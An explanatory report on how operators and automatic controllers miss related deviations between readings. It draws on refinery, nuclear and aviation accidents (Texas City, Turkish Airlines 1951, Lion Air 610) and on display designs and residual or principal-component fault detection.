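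| Wrong explanation | Level falling because the tower was warming | Bladder effect |
| Change hidden | False level and outflow readings; jammed alarm switch | Probably a clogged kill line; mud transfers |

The cases differ most in what would have helped. At Texas City, nobody seems to have compared inflow with outflow, and a calculated balance on the screen could have prompted someone to do so. During the pressure test on Deepwater Horizon, the crew had already compared the pressures and argued about the difference, so displaying it would not have given them new information. They needed a rule, agreed in advance, that unequal pressures mean a failed test.

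### Hindsight and the deviations nobody recorded

Investigators work back from the explosion, so they know which few readings mattered. The crew had those readings among hundreds of others and did not know an explosion was coming. Raza and colleagues cite a figure of about 26,000 alarms in a week on one drilling rig, or one every 23 seconds. The table above makes the Texas City error look absurd because it puts the transmitter's reading beside the true height of the liquid, which the operator never saw.

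The refinery's records show that the level had gone above the transmitter's range in 14 of the 18 earlier start-ups, so an off-scale level would have looked ordinary to the operator. None of those start-ups ended in such an explosion. An operator who treated every off-scale level as an emergency would have been wrong 14 times before the explosion, judging by the outcomes. However, these counts cover only a single reading. It would be fairer to judge the operator by how often feed had run for hours with the outlet shut.

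Criticism of the missing balance also doesn't rely on hindsight. CSB points out that operators should calculate one during a start-up, whatever the level gauge shows, and HSE had published its advice eight years earlier. The hindsight objection is stronger for the pressure test, because nobody had written down what counted as a failure, but the crew could still have seen at the time that pressure readings of 1,400 and zero were different.

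A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that accident files contain the deviations that crews missed and almost none of those they caught. Suppose one refinery has 1,000 coupled deviations and its crew catches 999, while another has two and its crew catches one. Each refinery would have a single accident report, and the two reports could look identical. We can't calculate how often operators miss deviations from such files, however many we collect.

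Claims about causes have the same gap. A tired operator was at the controls when the tower overflowed, but tired operators had also worked the preceding weeks of that schedule without an explosion. To estimate what fatigue adds, an investigator would have to compare accident rates on rested and tired shifts. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, made such a comparison for start-ups using 15 years of its records, and found incidents ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation. That is much better evidence that start-ups are dangerous than any single explosion during one.

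Inquiries can also agree on the events but disagree about the cause. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that BP's investigation stressed the staff's failure to follow procedures. CSB accepted that staff had departed from the procedure, but found similar departures in most earlier start-ups, under managers who certified the outdated instructions every year. Both descriptions are accurate, but CSB's is more useful for prevention because it explains why a different crew would probably have done the same.

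An earlier safety review at Texas City had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible, citing the level transmitter and its alarm. The accident showed that overfilling could happen, and that an experienced operator can know that feed is on and the outlet is shut without concluding that the vessel is filling. It does not show whether a display of the balance between inflow and outflow would have changed his mind. He might have dismissed the figure as another bad instrument reading, particularly because the level gauge and the silent alarm both seemed consistent with his view.

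## How automatic controllers hide and miss related changes

The liquid in the Texas City tower kept rising, so an accurate gauge with enough range would have exposed the fault. An automatic controller can hide even this kind of change by correcting the deviation fast enough to keep the reading normal while the fault continues. The remaining evidence is then how much correction the controller has to apply.

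### A steady level in a leaking tank

A feedback controller repeats a short cycle:

1. A sensor measures the reading that engineers want to hold steady, such as the level in a tank.
2. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint. The result is the error.
3. The controller uses the error to calculate a new position for a valve.
4. The valve changes the flow, the flow changes the level, and the sensor measures it again.

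A common rule for the third step is

inflow = baseline + Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time)

Here e is the error, and Kp and Ki are constants that engineers tune. With the Kp term alone, a leak leaves the level permanently a little low. If the controller adds 10 litres a minute for every centimetre that the level is low, it can supply an extra 20 litres a minute only while the level stays 2 centimetres low. The Ki term removes this remaining error because the sum keeps growing until the error is zero, so a better controller hides the leak more completely.

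Suppose a tank loses 100 litres a minute by design and a leak adds 20. The level dips, the controller raises the inflow to 120, and the level returns to its setpoint. The deviation has moved from the level to the inflow. If the valve can supply at most 130 litres a minute, and each centimetre of level represents 10 litres, larger leaks have these effects:

| Leak (litres a minute) | Inflow | Net change in contents | Level |
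|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Steady |
| 20 | 120 | 0 | Steady |
| 30 | 130 | 0 | Steady, with the valve at its limit |
| 35 | 130 | −5 | Falls half a centimetre a minute |
| 50 | 130 | −20 | Falls 2 centimetres a minute |

The level begins to fall only once the leak exceeds 30 litres a minute, when the controller can compensate no further. With a leak of 35 litres a minute, the tank's contents shrink by only 5 litres a minute, so an operator who judged the leak by the level would underestimate it by a factor of seven.

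An alarm on the inflow would help if the tank's normal use never changed, but if the equipment downstream draws anything from 80 to 115 litres a minute, an inflow of 120 looks only slightly high. The operator needs a material balance. If 120 litres a minute go in, 100 go out through the meter and the level is steady, then 20 litres a minute are unaccounted for.

Something similar happened in the Halden simulator, where emergency injection made up for most of the leak through the relief valve and the pressure hardly moved. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automatic control can hide a failure until the trend is beyond control, and that automatic systems should therefore monitor for unusual movements and fail in obvious ways.

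### One faulty altimeter on flight 1951

A controller can also cause an accident by correcting for a deviation that does not exist. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

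The aircraft on flight 1951 had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's return from the ground. During the approach, the right one read correctly and the left one read −8 feet. The automatic throttle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter's reading unless that altimeter reported a fault, and it reported none. With the flaps out for landing, the automatic throttle cuts the engines to idle for touchdown when its height reading is below 27 feet, so the false reading led it to cut them at about 2,000 feet.

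The autopilot was using the correct altimeter and kept following the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, its wings produced less lift, so the autopilot raised the nose to compensate. As in the leaking tank example, the controlled value, here the flight path, stayed where it should be while the nose angle rose and the speed fell. The autopilot could compensate this way only until the stall, the point at which the nose is too high for the wings to hold the aircraft up.

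| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10.24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | Engines go to idle; descent begins |
| 10.24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | Aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10.25:10 | 900 | 158 | Pilots select full landing flaps |
| 10.25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed drops below the selected value |
| 10.25:47 | 460 | 107 | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |

Several indicators contradicted the faulty radio altimeter. The first officer's display gave the correct radio height, and the ordinary altimeters, which work from air pressure, showed the aircraft well above the ground. Landing-gear warnings had sounded five times, starting when the aircraft was still thousands of feet up. The captain remarked on the radio altimeter, and about a minute before the stall warning, a third pilot, who was observing, said it had failed.

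The pilots had found the contradiction but did not know that the automatic throttle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying. Boeing's training and manuals for pilots did not include this fact, as Dekker found in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), a study for the Dutch Safety Board. The pilots were using the right autopilot, which had its own altimeter, and could reasonably have believed that this protected them.

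The displays showed the consequences. Both read "RETARD" where the pilots should have seen a message that the automatic throttle was holding a selected speed. The speed indicator showed the speed dropping, and its frame changed colour and flashed at 126 knots. The artificial horizon showed the nose too high.

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the pilots failed to monitor speed and nose angle. Dekker doesn't dispute what the displays showed, but argues that the failure was unusually hard to notice. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, so the pilots needed to descend and slow down together, and for about 70 seconds they wanted idle thrust. After that, they had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down, while they were reading the landing checklist.

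Other flights give this argument some support. The Dutch Safety Board learned of four similar incidents in which the crews disconnected the automatic throttle and landed safely. In all four, the aircraft was already in a settled approach on the glide path, where the crew would not have expected a sudden loss of thrust. The aircraft that crashed had also had the fault on each of the two previous days, and both crews coped. These cases show that pilots could catch the fault, though perhaps more easily when its effect did not resemble something they had asked for.

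### One vane and several warnings on the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Java on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) lists 189 and 157 deaths, respectively. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The details of the Lion Air crash here come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian transport safety committee that investigated it.

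A small vane on each side of the nose turns with the airflow and measures the angle of attack. On flight 610, the left vane was wrong by 21 degrees. Engineers had installed it the day before, and their test did not reveal the error. A new flight-control function called MCAS used this reading. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. KNKT concluded that MCAS was vulnerable because it relied on one vane at a time, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

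The computers also used the angle of attack to correct their calculations of speed and altitude, so the bad vane distorted those readings too.

| Indicator | Captain's side (left) | First officer's side (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, not displayed | 18° | −3° |
| Suggested nose angle during the take-off run | 1° down | 13° up |
| Speed just after take-off | 164 knots | 173 knots |
| Altitude half a minute later | 340 feet | 570 feet |

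The pilots saw messages that their speed readings disagreed, as did their altitude readings, and felt the control columns shake to warn of a stall. The level nose and fairly high speed contradicted the stall warning, but no message mentioned the vanes. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the answer could not show which altitude reading was correct, because the controller's screen displayed the altitude the aircraft itself was transmitting.

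Boeing had designed a warning message for this coupled deviation, to appear if the two vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But the software enabled the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

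The missing message mattered most on the ground. The crew of the previous flight had reported disagreements in speed and altitude, and an engineer flushed the pressure lines. According to KNKT, the maintenance steps for those two reports could not have revealed a misaligned vane, but the steps for a vane disagreement would have. The message might not have saved flight 610 once it was in the air, because the checklist for the message required no action.

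That earlier crew had faced the same fault. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong, and eventually cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. He controlled the aircraft well enough to finish the flight, but afterwards he did not report the column shaking or the trouble with the tail, so much of the evidence was missing from the record.

On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six and a half minutes. The captain repeatedly reversed it with a switch on his control column, but each time MCAS could act again five seconds later. He then handed control to the first officer, who made much smaller corrections, and within a minute the aircraft was diving.

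KNKT attributes the difference to the two men's training and experience. The captain's corrections may also have had the same effect as the tank's controller. They kept the altitude near 5,000 feet, so the first officer could tell little from the altimeter about how much correction the aircraft needed.

### Sensor voting and shared errors

In both accidents, a computer used one sensor while another of the same kind gave a different reading. The obvious remedy is to compare the two. From 2006, one supplier's automatic throttle for new 737s cut thrust for landing only if the two radio altimeters agreed within 20 feet. The altimeters on flight 1951 read −8 and nearly 2,000 feet, so they would have failed that test. But the aircraft had another supplier's equipment, which could not run the software. The Dutch Safety Board also found in tests that the comparison did not always prevent the fault.

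Comparing two sensors can reveal an error but not which sensor is wrong. This is enough if the controller can safely switch itself off. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree. A controller that has to keep running needs a third sensor, and engineers often have it use the median, the middle of the three values. If three altimeters read −8, 1,950 and 1,960 feet, the bad reading barely affects the median, which is 1,950, but pulls the average down to about 1,300.

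But if two altimeters both read −8, the median is −8 even though the third altimeter is correct. Voting works only if sensors rarely fail in the same way at once, and even a small share of common failures raises the risk considerably. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is about 3 in a million. If just 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance of a shared failure is 50 in a million. Adding a fourth identical sensor would hardly reduce that figure.

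An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after water froze inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors. France's accident investigators found that both had stuck at nearly the same angle. Because the two matched, the aircraft's computers rejected the readings from the sensor that worked. The crew was flying slowly to check the aircraft's stall protection, which depended on those sensors.

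Sensors can share an error in less obvious ways. Each vane on the 737 MAX turned two electrical sensors, one for the stall warning and one for the computer that passed the angle to MCAS. The two signals could agree and both be wrong because they came from the same vane. A pilot might have taken the shaking column and the nose-down push for two separate signs of a stall.

A sensor's check on itself has a similar weakness. The computer in the left altimeter on flight 1951 labelled −8 feet as usable, and it passed its self-test even after the crash. Boeing estimated that radio altimeters on this family of 737s gave a wrong height without a failure warning 456 times in 2008. It counted 2,075 other cases in which the altimeter displayed a fault or did not work. By those figures, about 18 per cent of the faults came without a warning.

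Comparing different kinds of measurement gives better protection. A pressure altimeter does not rely on radio echoes, so it is unlikely to go wrong at the same time as the radio altimeters and can catch a fault that affects both of them. But it measures height above sea level, while radio altimeters measure height above the ground. At Schiphol these heights are nearly the same, but over hills they can differ by thousands of feet, so software that compares them needs a map of the terrain or a very wide tolerance.

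Voting can also mask a failure. If the software discards a bad sensor without alerting anyone, the aircraft flies normally with less protection than the pilots think it has. Like the tank with its valve at 130 litres a minute, the aircraft has used up its margin with no change in the reading that people watch.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers generally automate whatever they can and leave an operator to monitor the result, catch what the controllers miss, and take over if they fail. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do this job. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which demands more skill than normal running, but they have had less practice because the automation does the routine work. An operator who has only been monitoring must also work out under pressure what the plant has been doing for the past half hour,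 which someone controlling it by hand would already know.

Bainbridge added that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for much longer than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. She reasoned from existing research and did not test the argument herself.

Flight 1951 shows how hard it can be to take over from an automatic controller. When the control columns shook to warn of a stall, the first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the automatic throttle was still on and pulled them back as the captain was taking control. The crew selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

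### How often people catch an automation failure

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor an automatic system in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers, who were not pilots, used a simplified flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a marker on a target, manage fuel, and watch engine gauges. An automatic system detected and corrected most of the faults on the gauges, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed.

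For half the volunteers, the automatic system caught a constant share of the faults, which was 87.5 per cent for some and 56.25 per cent for the rest. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

| Reliability of the automatic system | Missed faults that the volunteers caught |
|---|---|
| Constant | 33% |
| Changing every ten minutes | 82% |

Average reliability was the same in both halves of the experiment, so the difference probably came from whether reliability changed. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the effect seems to require competition from other tasks.

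Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) later moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where they were easier to see, but the effect persisted. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not correct it.

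These experiments are only partly relevant to coupled deviations. Each fault moved one gauge out of its normal range, so the volunteers never had to compare readings. The automation also failed far more often than a real controller would. Failures that happen once in several years are likely to be harder to catch, but a half-hour session with several failures cannot measure how much harder.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

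Neville Moray, a psychologist who worked on models of visual sampling, objected to the conclusion that people who miss failures are complacent. A person with several things to watch has to look away from each, so even someone following an ideal schedule misses some events. If a fault is visible for ten seconds and the best schedule allows one look every 30 seconds, a person who follows it perfectly catches only a third of the faults.

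Automation complacency, in Moray's sense, means checking an automatic system less often than its actual reliability warrants. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often a person should look and then record how often they do, because detection rates alone are not enough. The volunteers who caught 82 per cent monitored more effectively than those who caught 33 per cent, but they might have been checking the gauges more often than was sensible and doing worse on their other tasks as a result, while the second group was close to the ideal rate.

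This is a good objection to the word "complacency" but a weaker one to the practical warning, because if the best possible monitor would miss two failures out of three, designers should not rely on a monitor. The ideal rate is also hard to calculate outside a laboratory, because someone must value each task and each missed fault. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, include complacency among the hidden mental states that engineers use to predict performance, and warn that many of these are hard to define precisely or measure directly.

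On flight 1951, the speed was below its selected value for 24 seconds before the stall warning, and fell by about 1.5 knots a second on average. A pilot who checked the speed indicator every ten seconds would have had at least two chances to see that the speed was low, and by the second look it would probably have been 15 knots or more below the target. That supports the Dutch Safety Board's criticism, particularly with three pilots in the cockpit. But the flight recorders did not capture where the pilots were looking. The pilots may have neglected the speed indicator, or glanced at it and taken the falling speed for the slowdown they had asked for.

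## Displays and software that combine indicators

The screens at Texas City left the operator to compare inflow with outflow himself. Designers can display related readings so that a broken relation is easy to see, or they can have software check the relation and alert the crew.

### Readings that form one shape

In the 1990s, Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell set out the proximity compatibility principle for such displays. Under this principle, a display should place two readings close together when people have to combine them, and keep a reading separate when people need its exact value. Readings can be close in position, or they can share a colour, a scale or a single shape.

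A designer might draw a vessel's inflow and outflow as neighbouring bars and join their tops with a line. The line tilts when the flows differ, so the operator can see a mismatch without subtracting one reading from the other. Psychologists call the tilt an emergent feature because neither bar has it alone.

After Three Mile Island, designers of nuclear displays extended this idea to polygons. Eight readings run along eight spokes, scaled so that every normal value has the same length, and a line joins the ends. In normal running the result is a regular octagon. Suppose level and pressure are on neighbouring spokes and each changes by 20 per cent of its normal length:

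| Level | Pressure | Area of the polygon | Side between the two spokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | Up 20% | 10.5% larger | Keeps its direction |
| Up 20% | Down 20% | 0.5% smaller | Turns by 26 degrees |

A stuck relief valve produces the second pattern. The polygon hardly changes in size, so the operator has to notice that it has become lopsided. That is fairly easy if level and pressure are on neighbouring spokes and harder if they are on opposite sides. Eight readings form 28 pairs, but a polygon puts only eight of those pairs side by side, so the designer has to guess which pairs will matter. The regular shape also represents only one operating state. During a start-up, normal readings would distort it unless the software rescaled the spokes.

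### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen published the theory of ecological interface design in 1992. They started from the problem that designers cannot foresee every fault. But physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy, hold during any fault. If a display shows how these laws require the readings to relate to each other, an operator may be able to see an unforeseen fault because the readings will no longer fit that relationship.

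In this method, designers first describe the plant at five levels, from abstract to concrete: its overall purpose, its mass and energy balances, its general functions, its individual equipment, and the location of that equipment. Conventional screens mostly show the equipment. Designers then fit the graphics to three kinds of operator behaviour: responding skilfully to what they see, applying rules that link a familiar sign to an action, and reasoning from knowledge of how the plant works. Operators need to reason this way when no rule fits.

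A simple ecological display of a tank might show the inflow as a horizontal bar along the top and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, with a line joining their right-hand ends and the level drawn in between. Vicente used a graphic of this kind in laboratory studies of two simulated reservoirs. For the tank that normally takes in and releases 100 litres a minute, a leak of 20 litres a minute would look like this:

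| Situation | Inflow | Metered outflow | Line | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 100 | 100 | Upright | Still |
| Filling on purpose | 120 | 100 | Leans towards filling | Rises |
| Leak, with a controller compensating | 120 | 100 | Leans towards filling | Still |
| Leak, with the controller off | 100 | 100 | Upright | Falls |

In both leaks, the line does not match the movement of the level. In the third row, a screen showing only the level would look normal because the controller has masked the leak.

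This graphic would have been less useful at Three Mile Island, because no meter measured the steam escaping through the relief valve. A plot of pressure against temperature, with a curve marking where water boils, would have shown a more relevant constraint. At the normal pressure of 2,235 psig, water boils at about 653°F (345°C), and a reactor's hottest water is usually at about 600°F. At 1,600 psig, it boils at about 606°F. The crew would have seen the dot marking the reactor's current state approach the curve, and its reaching the curve would have given them a reason to distrust the pressurizer level. After the accident, American plants added a meter showing how far the water was from boiling.

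All these graphics depend on their sensors. If the tank's outflow meter sticks at 100 while the true outflow is 120, the picture matches the third row of the table. An operator can see the contradiction and send someone to check, although the display doesn't identify its cause.

Designers create a worse problem when they fill a gap in the instruments with a calculated value. Suppose the tank has no outflow meter, and software calculates the outflow from the inflow and the level. During the hidden leak, the display would show 120 litres a minute in and 120 out. The displayed figures would always balance, because the software calculates the outflow as if nothing leaks.

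### Tests with operators

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays on Halden's full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. Six licensed crews from the plant that the simulator copied took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The designers had drawn ecological displays only for the turbine side, so the results concern only the turbine operators.

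The operators used three types of display. Traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and equipment. Advanced displays added small trend graphs and some combined graphics to those diagrams. Ecological displays included mass and energy balances. Alarms looked the same in all three.

Each crew ran six scenarios. Procedures covered the faults in three, while the other three required the operators to work out a solution. Lau and colleagues scored the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed. An expert watched and gave 0 to 3 points for each item on a list of desirable actions.

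Averaged over all conditions, the type of display made no significant difference to scores (p = 0.41). Its effect depended on the type of scenario and the phase (p = 0.02), and this interaction accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Operators with ecological displays did markedly better than the others before the first alarm in unfamiliar scenarios, and about the same in all other conditions.

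The displays helped when a coupled deviation raised no alarm, so this is the most relevant experiment on displays in the nuclear field. It is small, with only six scores, one per crew, for each combination of display, scenario type and phase. The scores mix omissions, response times and strategy, so they don't show how many operators noticed a given fault. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for the operators' own ratings of workload. If a display improves performance by making the work easier, that adjustment removes part of its benefit.

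The theory had predicted an advantage after the alarm as well, at least in the unfamiliar scenarios. Lau and colleagues suggest that the later phase involved less problem-solving and that operators used the same controls with every display. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

The new displays were probably at a disadvantage because the operators had seven hours of instruction on them, compared with years of work at a plant whose panels the traditional displays reproduced. But people may pay more attention to a new display than to one they have used for a year. Testing the same crews again months later would help separate these effects.

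A larger study compared overview displays, which summarize a whole plant on one screen. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, tested three prototypes with 48 experienced control-room operators, who watched for process deviations while doing a second task:

- **Calm Water** displayed nothing for a normal reading. If a reading deviated, a coloured tag appeared, farther from the centre for larger deviations.
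- **Heat Map** used coloured cells for the present and recent state of each reading.
- **Visual Thesaurus** used a different shape for each kind of gauge, with a coloured outline for its state.

Operators detected deviations most accurately with the Calm Water display and generally preferred it. They responded most slowly and reported the highest workload with Visual Thesaurus, but it somewhat helped their awareness of the plant's condition, so Calm Water was not best on every measure of understanding.

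Practice helped operators even within a session of about two hours. In the second trial, they reported less workload and answered questions about the plant's condition better. A short test can therefore underrate a display that takes longer to learn.

The prototypes mark how far each reading is from its own normal value, so the study is weaker evidence about relations between readings. Calm Water would show two tags if level were far above normal and pressure far below. If each were only 0.8 standard deviations from normal, it would probably show an empty screen, even though that combination is abnormal.

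The third comparison comes from the experiment at the Politecnico di Torino with the simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe what observers saw as the volunteers worked with procedures on paper, on screen, or on screen with an AI aid.

Extra information often competed with what was already on the screen. Several people did not notice the AI aid's suggestion at first, and others skipped steps in it. Many preferred the on-screen procedure. People who tried to follow both sometimes found that the two seemed to conflict, and then stopped using the aid.

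Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and ask for the AI's suggestion only if they need it. This could make operators less dependent on the software when an alarm has already alerted them. The advice is poor when a deviation triggers no alarm, because an operator who has noticed nothing has no reason to ask. A designer could show the detected mismatch immediately and hide the recommended action until the operator asks for it.

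Some failures came from the layout rather than the quality of the advice. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The volunteers had about an hour of training, so experienced operators might make fewer such mistakes.

### Detection by residuals

Software can check a relation continuously, including when nobody is looking at the screen. The simplest method uses a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value that other measurements imply. For the tank, the residual of the material balance is

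r = inflow − outflow − rate of change of contents

With the hidden leak, r = 120 − 100 − 0 = 20 litres a minute. Without a leak, r should be zero apart from measurement error. Suppose the random errors have a standard deviation of 3 litres a minute for each flow meter and 2 for the rate calculated from the level. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 2²), or about 4.7, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound at about 14 litres a minute.

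A leak of 20 litres a minute exceeds this limit, but a leak of 5 is well below it. The software can detect the smaller leak by averaging 16 independent samples, which cuts the random error to 1.2 and the limit to 3.5 but delays detection. Averaging does not correct a meter that always reads 5 litres a minute too high, and this error produces the same residual as a real leak.

An alert therefore still needs a diagnosis. Engineers can narrow the causes by calculating several residuals that depend on different sensors. Suppose the tank's software also compares the inflow meter with the flow expected from the valve position, and the outflow meter with a second meter downstream:

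| Fault | Material balance | Inflow against valve position | Outflow against second meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from the tank | Off | Normal | Normal |
| Inflow meter wrong | Off | Off | Normal |
| Outflow meter wrong | Off | Normal | Off |
| Level gauge drifting | Off | Normal | Normal |

This pattern can identify a fault in either flow meter, but it can't distinguish a leak from a drifting level gauge. More computing power wouldn't help tell them apart. Another sensor would, such as a second level gauge of a different kind, and so would sending an operator to look.

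### Detection by principal components

Engineers can't write an equation for every relation between readings in a large plant, but principal component analysis can estimate these relations from records of normal operation. It finds the directions in which the readings vary most, keeps a few, and flags departures from those as possible faults. It may need far fewer than a hundred components to describe a hundred readings if most of the readings respond to the same changes in load, temperature and flow.

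Two standardized readings with a correlation of 0.9 have two components. The readings' shared movement, (z1 + z2)/√2, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation. Their difference, (z1 − z2)/√2, accounts for the other 5 per cent. If the software keeps only the shared movement, it predicts that both readings will equal their average. The squared prediction error, usually called Q, is what remains:

Q = (z1 − z2)² / 2

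In normal running, Q averages 0.1. Readings of +2 and +2 give Q = 0, while +2 and −2 give Q = 8, 80 times the normal average. The T-squared statistic also detects the second pair, but it can become unstable when many readings are closely correlated, because it divides by very small variations. Engineers therefore often calculate T-squared for the components they keep and Q for everything else.

The software can also list how much each reading contributes to Q, though the list may mislead. Suppose the first sensor fails and reads +2 while the second correctly reads 0. The software predicts +1 for both, so each reading differs from its prediction by 1, and the healthy sensor accounts for half of Q. With dozens of related sensors, one bad instrument can increase the listed contributions of many good ones.

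The method also depends on which data engineers choose to represent normal running. If the plant had a small leak the whole time those data were collected, the software treats the leak as normal. Q, like T-squared, can give false alarms during a start-up. Residuals from physical equations work better in a new operating state if the equations cover it, but principal components are easier to apply where nobody has a good physical model.

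### The Idaho support system and PRO-AID

*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory combined a diagnostic program with control-room displays and tested the combination with licensed crews. The program, PRO-AID, came from Argonne National Laboratory. Engineers give it a diagram of pipes, components and sensors, and it derives normal values from steady operation. It then uses conservation equations to identify faults that could explain a mismatch. When it finds one, the display highlights the suspect equipment in yellow-green and can open a procedure.

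Researchers applied PRO-AID to the system that continuously draws off, cleans and returns a reactor's primary water. In one simulated fault, the line carrying water away from the reactor developed a small leak. PRO-AID detected it within 18 seconds, while the first plant alarm came after 26 minutes. In another, a seal on a reactor coolant pump leaked too slowly to set off any alarm. PRO-AID identified the seal as the source within seconds, and the crew confirmed the diagnosis from pressure readings in about two minutes.

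The gain in time is impressive, although each figure comes from one simulated fault. PRO-AID could place the first leak only somewhere between an isolation valve and a set of filters, and couldn't tell whether the pipe was broken or blocked. According to Ulrich and colleagues, the plant had too few sensors for a more exact diagnosis.

Two crews of three operators tried the system in August 2016, and a third crew tried it in August 2017. Only the third crew used live diagnoses. The 2016 display used results that PRO-AID had produced earlier from recorded simulator data. Ulrich and colleagues collected comments but did not measure whether crews diagnosed more faults correctly. The first two crews handled nearly the same fault with the old panels, a new digital display and the full support system, so they could have learned from the repetition.

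The comments are still useful, because they come from people who run a reactor:

- They liked getting a diagnosis before the alarms, but wanted to see how PRO-AID had reached it.
- They strongly preferred trend graphs to numbers alone, though too many graphs could cause what they called "death by information".
- They disliked screens that kept everything grey until something went wrong.
- They wanted a list of past faults to help them judge a new one.

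The operators also worried about tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on a few readings and neglects the rest. In the leak scenario, they thought the highlighted equipment might draw attention away from the most important clue, the reduced flow in the line. A wrong diagnosis could do more harm, because the display would direct everyone to the wrong place. Ulrich and colleagues answer that operators can dismiss the message and see the suspect component among related ones. They describe no scenario that tested this answer by giving a crew a wrong diagnosis.

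In a second version, for the turbine, the team scripted four warnings based on simple checks. One compared a steam valve's position with the flow through it, and another compared a bearing's vibration with that of its neighbours. When the software classified a sensor as faulty, it replaced the reading with an estimate and displayed a message about the change. This helps if the sensor is at fault, but it removes the evidence from the main display if the plant is at fault, so the original reading should stay visible beside the estimate.

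The 2017 crew asked for a delay between fault messages because they feared another kind of alarm flood. Ulrich and colleagues consider the delay unnecessary, because software that finds the root cause can replace hundreds of alarms with one message. That would work if there were a single fault and the software diagnosed it correctly. It would be much harder in an accident like Three Mile Island, where a relief valve was stuck and feedwater valves were closed at the same time.

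### Language-model agents in plants

Since 2025, several research groups have connected large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, to industrial plants. An agent here is a program in which a language model receives data, chooses a step and may call other software. It is important to check which component of such a system finds the fault, because the system can seem to take over the operator's whole job.

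Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, built a detector for attacks on a research water-treatment plant. It receives 30 seconds of sensor and valve data at a time and calculates slopes, variation and how often valves switch. Fixed rules then check for four kinds of attack. Some of the rules combine readings. One checks for a tank level that rises steadily during pump or valve activity, and another for a switching valve together with an oscillating flow or level. A language model gets the data only if no rule matches, and other software rejects physically implausible answers.

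The detector caught all four attacks in its main test within one time step of their start, and gave no false alarms. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, caught one and raised 273 false alarms. But Kampourakis and colleagues had tuned the rules to this plant and these attacks, and the main test covered only the first 1,400 of 449,920 rows of data. They also ran the detector over 10,000 rows, and it raised two further alarms that they judged to be real.

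Replacing one language model with another did not change the final results, and Kampourakis and colleagues state that the model is not the main detector. They did not report a run without a language model, so its contribution could be close to zero. The comparison with the isolation forest also favors their system, because they say that method doesn't capture the relation between valves and sensors. A comparison with a detector based on residuals or principal components would have been more informative.

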